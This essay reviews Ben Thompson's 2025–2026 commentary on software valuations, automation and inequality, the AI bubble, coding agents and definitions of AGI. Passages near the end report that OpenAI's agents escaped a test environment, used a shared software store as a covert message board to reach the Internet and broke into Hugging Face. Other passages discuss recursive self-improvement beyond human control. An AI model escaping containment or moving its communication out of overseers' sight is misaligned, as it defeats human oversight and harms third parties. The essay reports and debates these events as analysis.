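Investors were less patient, and by January 2026 the shares of software companies had fallen a long way. Thompson discussed the reasons with the president of the payments company Stripe in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, recorded on 27 January. Collison mentioned worries that customers might write their own software with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and that they might employ fewer people and so need fewer user licenses.

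Thompson did not think the first would ruin the industry. He said American companies do well by focusing on what they are good at and paying others for the rest. He thought the safest products were systems of record, which hold a company's authoritative data on things like staff and pay. Collison pointed out that Anthropic itself had just installed one, Workday.

Thompson thought the second worry was more serious. A customer that cuts its staff from 1,000 to 800 pays a fifth less for per-seat software, even if the software is as useful as before. He also thought AI might lead to many more tiny businesses, which would sign up for simple products online or make their own, and would not be worth a salesperson's time.

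He concluded that the real damage to software companies was to their growth, and that people who expected the companies to go to zero were wrong. A standard formula values a company at roughly next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate. If investors require 10 per cent and expect 5 per cent growth for ever, they will pay 20 times the cash flow. If they expect no growth, they will pay 10 times, so the shares lose half their value even if the company has lost no customers. Thompson added that these companies pay their staff heavily in shares, on the assumption that the companies will one day be very large.

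He was still applying his January 2025 view, here to share prices. He told Collison that he used AI mainly to search more efficiently and sometimes to critique his drafts, but not to write.

### Whether people would still have work

At the start of January 2026 Thompson considered a much longer timescale. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked in *Capital in the 22nd Century* what would happen to inequality if machines could do all human work. They started from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

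Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital, meaning everything productive apart from labour, has needed people to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands. So as capital accumulates, each unit of it earns less, while workers become more valuable. Whether the owners' total income rises depends on how fast the return falls. Suppose capital worth 100 earns 10 per cent a year, an income of 10. If its owners double it and the return drops to 4 per cent, their income falls to 8. If the return only drops to 8 per cent, their income rises to 16. The first case resembles history, in which capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent.

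They argue that the second case applies under full automation. Robots don't need people to operate them, so they stay useful as their number grows, and nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns them. People with no capital could no longer catch up by working. Trammell and Patel think only a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could then keep inequality from becoming extreme.

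Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He asked whether it would matter who owned the machines if they could make everything and everybody's material wants were met. He also found the scenario implausible, because he thought it more realistic that people would lose control of an AI that capable than that it would obey the property law of 2025. His other reason was the history of farming, which employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and 1 per cent two centuries later. In between, people had invented kinds of work that nobody on a farm could have imagined.

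The question about ownership leaves out how people with nothing to sell would get the goods. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, quotes Thompson's doubts about property rights and largely shares them, but he points out that people without capital or valuable labour would need redistribution or charity to survive. He adds that a very small tax would be enough in a world that rich. Thompson expected ideas about property to change considerably as abundance arrived, which is fairly close to what Trammell and Patel wanted, although he called their proposal authoritarian.

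The history of farming does not settle the matter either. Displaced farm workers found better jobs because employers needed people in factories and offices, and Trammell and Patel are asking what happens when employers don't need people.

Thompson's best argument is that people want other people. He expected listeners to prefer a human podcaster, mistakes included, and lovers to prefer a human partner, who would not be impressed by perfect goods made by robots. He also expected art to gain value from having a human maker. If envy survives in a world of plenty, as Trammell and Patel assume, the desire for human company should survive too, and it would create paid work. Imas makes an economist's version of this argument in *What will be scarce?*, in which spending moves from automated goods to a "relational sector" where the person providing the service is part of its value.

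Trammell took this seriously enough to write a second essay about it. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published in March 2026, begins by showing how Thompson's side could win. Let K be the quantity of goods that machines provide and L the quantity that only people can provide, such as live concerts, and suppose that a consumer's satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

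Machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1, so this consumer has no strong preference for human work. But the value of one more machine-made good falls quickly as such goods become plentiful, and prices follow the value of the last unit. With L fixed at 1, labour is the only thing that stays scarce, so its share of spending rises from about 9 per cent when K is 1 to about 52 per cent when K is 5 and about 99 per cent when K is 10.

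He then argues that the real world probably won't work like this. Labour would not be the only scarce thing, since nobody can make more natural beaches, and patents keep some products scarce by design. Armies and litigants want more than their rivals have, so their spending may never level off. Enjoying another person's work also takes time, so a concert that people enjoy today may lose its audience, even if it is free, to machine-made entertainment that is far better in every respect except that no human made it. Arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up only 1.1 per cent of the American economy.

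Trammell distinguishes labour's share of income from wages. People could have jobs, and even rising pay, while their share of a vastly larger economy fell towards zero. Thompson could therefore be right that human work will survive and still have no answer to the worry about inequality. His favourite example, podcasting, does not help him, because a podcast costs almost nothing to distribute and one host can serve millions of listeners. An economy of podcasters could pay a few people extremely well while most others only listened. In a footnote, Thompson said he was encouraging his daughter to pursue art and also working hard to build up some capital for her.

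## Agents, the bubble and a new definition of AGI, March to December 2026

In November 2025 Thompson was sure that AI was a bubble, but he thought some good might come of it. In Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* he pointed to OpenAI, which had agreed to $1.4 trillion in deals on reported revenue of $13 billion. He expected the bubble to end as they usually do, with a recession and many bankruptcies.

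Thompson based his hopes on two books about earlier bubbles. Carlota Perez argues that speculators pay for infrastructure that later businesses get cheaply, like the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt telecoms companies left behind after the dot-com crash. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber add that a bubble leads many people to build related things at the same time, which makes each project less risky. Thompson saw a problem with applying Perez's argument to AI, because much of the money goes on chips that most big cloud companies write off over five years. He had more hope for new chip factories and power stations, which would still be useful after a crash.

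Four months later, in *Agents Over Bubbles* (16 March 2026), Thompson said he no longer thought AI was in a bubble, though he admitted that his confidence might be the best evidence of one. He had concluded from the new coding agents that the industry needed all the computing power it was buying.

### Three stages and what they cost to run

Thompson divides the history of language models into three stages. The first began in November 2022, when ChatGPT showed the public what the models could do. But it made things up, and users had to know what to ask for and check the answers. The second began in September 2024 with o1, which took over some of the checking by examining its own reasoning before it answered. The third began in December 2025, when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, started to correctly complete tasks that took hours. OpenAI's Codex became similarly capable at about the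 same time.

Claude Code was running on Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic had released in November to little fanfare. Thompson therefore gave much of the credit to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its progress and checks its work. The harness has the model write some code, runs the code, and has the model try again if the code fails. Because an ordinary program does the checking, the result no longer depends on the model evaluating its own work. In 2023 Thompson had written that reliability could come from a human editor or a conventional program, and the harness uses a conventional program without waiting for a human editor.

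He limited this claim to work that a program can verify, such as coding. The limit matters because a test finds only the faults its writer anticipated. An automatic check would have caught the company missing from his Deep Research report only if the person who wrote the check already knew about that company.

Each stage needs more computing power per request, and people also make more requests as the product becomes more useful. The two effects multiply, as these invented numbers illustrate:

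| Stage | Tokens per request | Requests a day | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Reasoning model | 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Agent making 20 calls to a reasoning model | 100,000 | 30 | 3,000,000 |

This user makes three times as many requests as before and uses 600 times as many tokens. These figures don't include the ordinary processors that run the agent's tools, which Thompson lists as a further cost.

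He also noted that all the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, reported more demand than they could supply. But they had said the same in November 2025, and he had replied then that the industry would eventually overshoot anyway, so the agents were the only new part of his argument. Using more tokens also doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue. If the price of a token fell 600-fold, the user in the table would pay no more than at the start.

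### A few people with many agents

Thompson had been disappointed that most people lacked the initiative to get much out of chatbots. He thought this mattered less with agents, because the agent directs the model and one person can direct several agents. A small number of people could then create enormous demand for computing power.

The arithmetic supports him. If ten employees at a company of 1,000 each run ten agents at the rate in the table, together they use 300 million tokens a day. If the other 990 use a chatbot, they use about five million in total.

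This is compatible with his January 2025 forecast that most companies would take years to change. Heavy use by a few people can use up data centre capacity long before it affects the average firm's results, and most of the executives in the Yotzov survey had seen no effect on productivity. But in *Agents Over Bubbles*, Thompson seems to expect much faster change. He wrote that agents would raise companies' revenue as well as cut their costs, and that executives would find it impossible to resist replacing employees who are hard to manage and motivate. He expected deep layoffs, partly because smaller competitors built around AI would soon be catching up.

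He later moved away from the faster timetable. In May, Stratechery (2026) cited OpenAI's new company for helping customers deploy AI as support for his view that executives would have to impose the technology from above, as they had with the mainframe. In August, Thompson (2026) gave a new reason for delay in *Autonomy and Innovation*, drawn from computer security, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

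An attacker loses little when an automated attack fails. A defender who lets an agent patch software can break a working system, so companies keep a person involved, and that person is slower than the attack. Thompson expected established companies to be just as cautious with other uses of AI because they have a business to lose, while a startup will probably fail anyway and may as well automate everything. He therefore expected AI to strengthen the incumbents at first and help startups displace them in the very long run.

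Thompson said that automating defence has a negative expected value, which is true only if nobody attacks. For example, if an automatic patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 million outage, its expected cost is $20,000. If leaving the security hole open brings a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million break-in, the expected cost of waiting is $100,000. A better argument is that a manager may be blamed for an outage the patch caused but not for a break-in it would have prevented. Thompson expected companies to automate defence only after repeated attacks.

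The essay also responds to Sam Altman, who had just admitted that he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt software companies much sooner, and blamed the economy's inertia for the delay. Thompson replied that GPT-4 had also made too many mistakes for anyone to trust it with the work. His 2025 account had attributed the delay only to companies' habits and business models.

### Whether the money lasts

By August, Thompson was worried that investors would run out of money before AI earned enough to pay them back. In *Nvidia's Risky Business*, reprinted in the Stratechery digest *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), he told the story of Jay Cooke, the banker who agreed in 1870 to finance the Northern Pacific railway. When institutions declined the bonds, Cooke sold them to the public through 1,500 salesmen. His bank's collapse in 1873 set off a long depression.

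Thompson saw companies moving towards riskier finance in the same way. Until recently, big technology companies had paid for data centres out of their profits. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon then borrowed $108 billion in 2025 and another $194 billion by 7 July 2026, and Google announced plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Nvidia was arranging $500 billion from outside investors and offering to bear part of the loss if its chips lost their value. Some of that money would come from pension funds and insurers, which normally seek safe investments.

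Thompson made the same point on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. Long (龙) reports in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？* that Thompson said he believed in AI but worried whether the industry could hold out until the returns came. He thought a crash would be painful but would not stop AI, and would leave surplus power as its most useful legacy.

In September he repeated that he saw no bubble in computing capacity, only a possible problem of timing. He was using "bubble" more narrowly than in 2025, when he meant spending far ahead of revenue that would end in bankruptcies but also leave useful infrastructure. The Northern Pacific, for example, finished its line after several bankruptcies and is now part of a profitable company, but investors who had bought Cooke's bonds still lost money.

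### AI that learns continuously

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, congratulated OpenAI on its model GPT-6 Astra and declared on X that AGI had arrived. Two days later, in Stratechery's *Write Things Down*, Thompson wrote that Huang was entitled to say so because nobody agrees on what AGI means, but offered his own definition: "AGI is AI that learns continuously." No current language model, including Astra, met that definition, because a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use it.

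His example was a home server he had been planning with the help of Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended in January 2026. Memory chips were expensive then and far more expensive by August. Claude kept getting the prices wrong and urging him to wait for them to fall.

The example is weak because a stale fact is easy to correct, and a web search or a one-line note would have supplied the August price. Dwarkesh Patel had made a stronger case in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. After spending more than 100 hours building language-model tools for his podcast, he complained that they did not get better at the work as a human editor would. He argued that nobody would learn the saxophone if each pupil were sent away at the first mistake and the next one were given written notes on what had gone wrong, however good the notes became.

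Thompson considered the argument that AGI had arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, which writes notes on what it is doing and reads them when it returns to a task. He decided that this didn't count as AGI but that the difference might not matter, since people have also advanced mostly by writing things down. Reece accepted Thompson's definition and replied that stored memory was now almost indistinguishable from learning. His own Codex folder held 7 megabytes of notes, more than a million words.

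Reece is probably right about facts and preferences. But Patel's objection concerns skill, which people acquire by practice and often can't put into words. One way to settle the question would be to give an agent the same kind of job 50 times and see whether it was still improving once its notes had stopped growing. Neither Thompson nor Reece reports such a test.

Thompson doesn't mention his January 2025 definition in the essay or explain why he replaced it. The new definition is based on how the system works rather than on its results, so a frozen model that handled insurance claims reliably would have met the old definition but not the new one. By his own account in March, coding agents had already come close to the old threshold in their field, so he seems to have made the standard harder to meet as systems approached it.

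A more charitable reading is that an agent would need continual learning to meet the old definition in practice, because by learning on the job it could fill the gaps in a company's written procedures that had worried Thompson in 2025. He does not make that argument himself.

### What each definition would count

The same piece of work can count towards AGI under one definition and not under the other. If a language model proved a theorem that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, the proof would not count under Thompson's 2026 definition, because a model with fixed weights can find a proof. That would be an odd result for a definition of general intelligence.

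Under the 2025 definition, the proof would be some evidence of AGI but little evidence of reliability. A low success rate is good enough when a program can reject failed proofs, because each failure wastes only computing time. An employer who has to find the mistakes by hand needs a much higher success rate.

*Apple and a Hacker's Future*, which Thompson and Sharp also reprint, describes an example from Thompson's own computer that autumn. While restarting a monitoring tool on his Mac Mini, Claude found that an intruder had planted software there to mine cryptocurrency. It stopped running commands and warned him. Thompson then used Claude to trace the break-in to a four-second period and remove the malware. Claude's weights were fixed throughout, so none of this counts toward AGI under the 2026 definition.

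It does get credit under the 2025 definition, but one success doesn't show how often it would succeed, and Thompson wiped the machine afterwards anyway. He had written in August that established companies still kept people in the loop because they feared costly mistakes. Under that definition, AI was at most AGI for particular jobs, because employers did not yet trust it with the rest.

### Volition, overhangs and superintelligence

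In Stratechery's *Write Things Down*, Thompson also argued that AI lacks volition and any sense of morality. That means it isn't superintelligent either by his 2025 test, which was whether AI could come up with the tasks itself. He thinks models have absorbed what people wrote without the motives that made them write it.

He applied this to the Hugging Face incident. During training, OpenAI's agents had turned a shared software store into a message board and later used it to reach the Internet. Patel called this a conspiracy. Thompson saw programs writing things down to pursue a goal OpenAI had given them, with no instructions about what to avoid. He may be right, but an AI that never chooses its own ends could still be dangerous and far more capable than people. The agents had worked out intermediate steps that nobody had asked for, and Thompson himself accepts that a badly chosen goal could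 lead to catastrophe.

That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced models. In a 14 September update, *Pacing the Frontier, AI's Digital Limits, AI Commissars*, Thompson called the proposal unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI (Stratechery, 2026). He would rather take his chances than have governments regulate intelligence. "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well," he wrote, in a passage that Reece (2026) quoted with some unease. Thompson is judging what is worth risking, which leaves open how large the risk is.

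A week later, in *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) discussed the laboratories' interests. He believed Amodei's concern was sincere, but noted that a pause would also be good for business. He uses "overhang" to mean a problem that builds up because models improve faster than everything around them can adjust.

One such problem is that models have become good enough for customers to care about other things. Anthropic had required Fable customers to let it keep their data for at least a month. Many balked, usage stayed fairly low, and the company dropped the condition with Fable 5.1. Thompson also retreated from his March claim that Anthropic and OpenAI would profit because an agent's model and harness have to be built together. Microsoft now let customers choose the model inside its agent, and he had built a harness himself.

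Meta had built Muse, which Thompson considered the best personal agent, on a model that was not state of the art. He argued that a pause would give Anthropic and OpenAI time to make products as hard to leave as Muse. They could also move computing power from training to serving customers and lower their prices, and they would need less capital. He had to correct his point about capital, because he had first written that Anthropic's profits left out the cost of training.

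Thompson thought a pause would make security worse because existing models can already attack software, while defenders need better ones to repair it without breaking anything. His argument holds only if better models help defenders more than attackers, but he had stressed that both need the same skills.

Amodei's motives alone don't settle whether his warning is true. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is as suspicious of Amodei's interests as Thompson is, and points out that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay Anthropic's flotation. But Karpf draws the opposite conclusion, that the industry cannot restrain itself and oversight needs serious government penalties behind it.

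Thompson says Amodei's real fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human control, and that he is open to debating it. The best-known case for expecting this soon is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, companies could run vast numbers of copies of it and make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

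That could happen without either of the ingredients Thompson considers missing. People can supply the goal of building a better model, and they can train each new model on what the previous one found, even if the previous model's own weights never change. Thompson described the beginnings of such a process in January 2025, when he wrote about DeepSeek. His better answer is that experiments need chips, power and money, all of which were scarce.

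In November he added permission to the list. The morning after the midterm elections, Thompson (2026) wrote in *AI on the Ballot* that voters had approved nearly every local measure against data centres. The new governor of Texas had promised to halt their construction, but the man she beat had already stopped issuing new permits, so that race offered voters no real choice. Thompson did not claim that the opposition would be permanent, but he thought that if it lasted, computing power would stay scarce, the laboratories could spend less on racing one another, and people would have more time to adapt. "Maybe this is a break we needed," he wrote, though he still expected demand for AI to overcome the opposition eventually.
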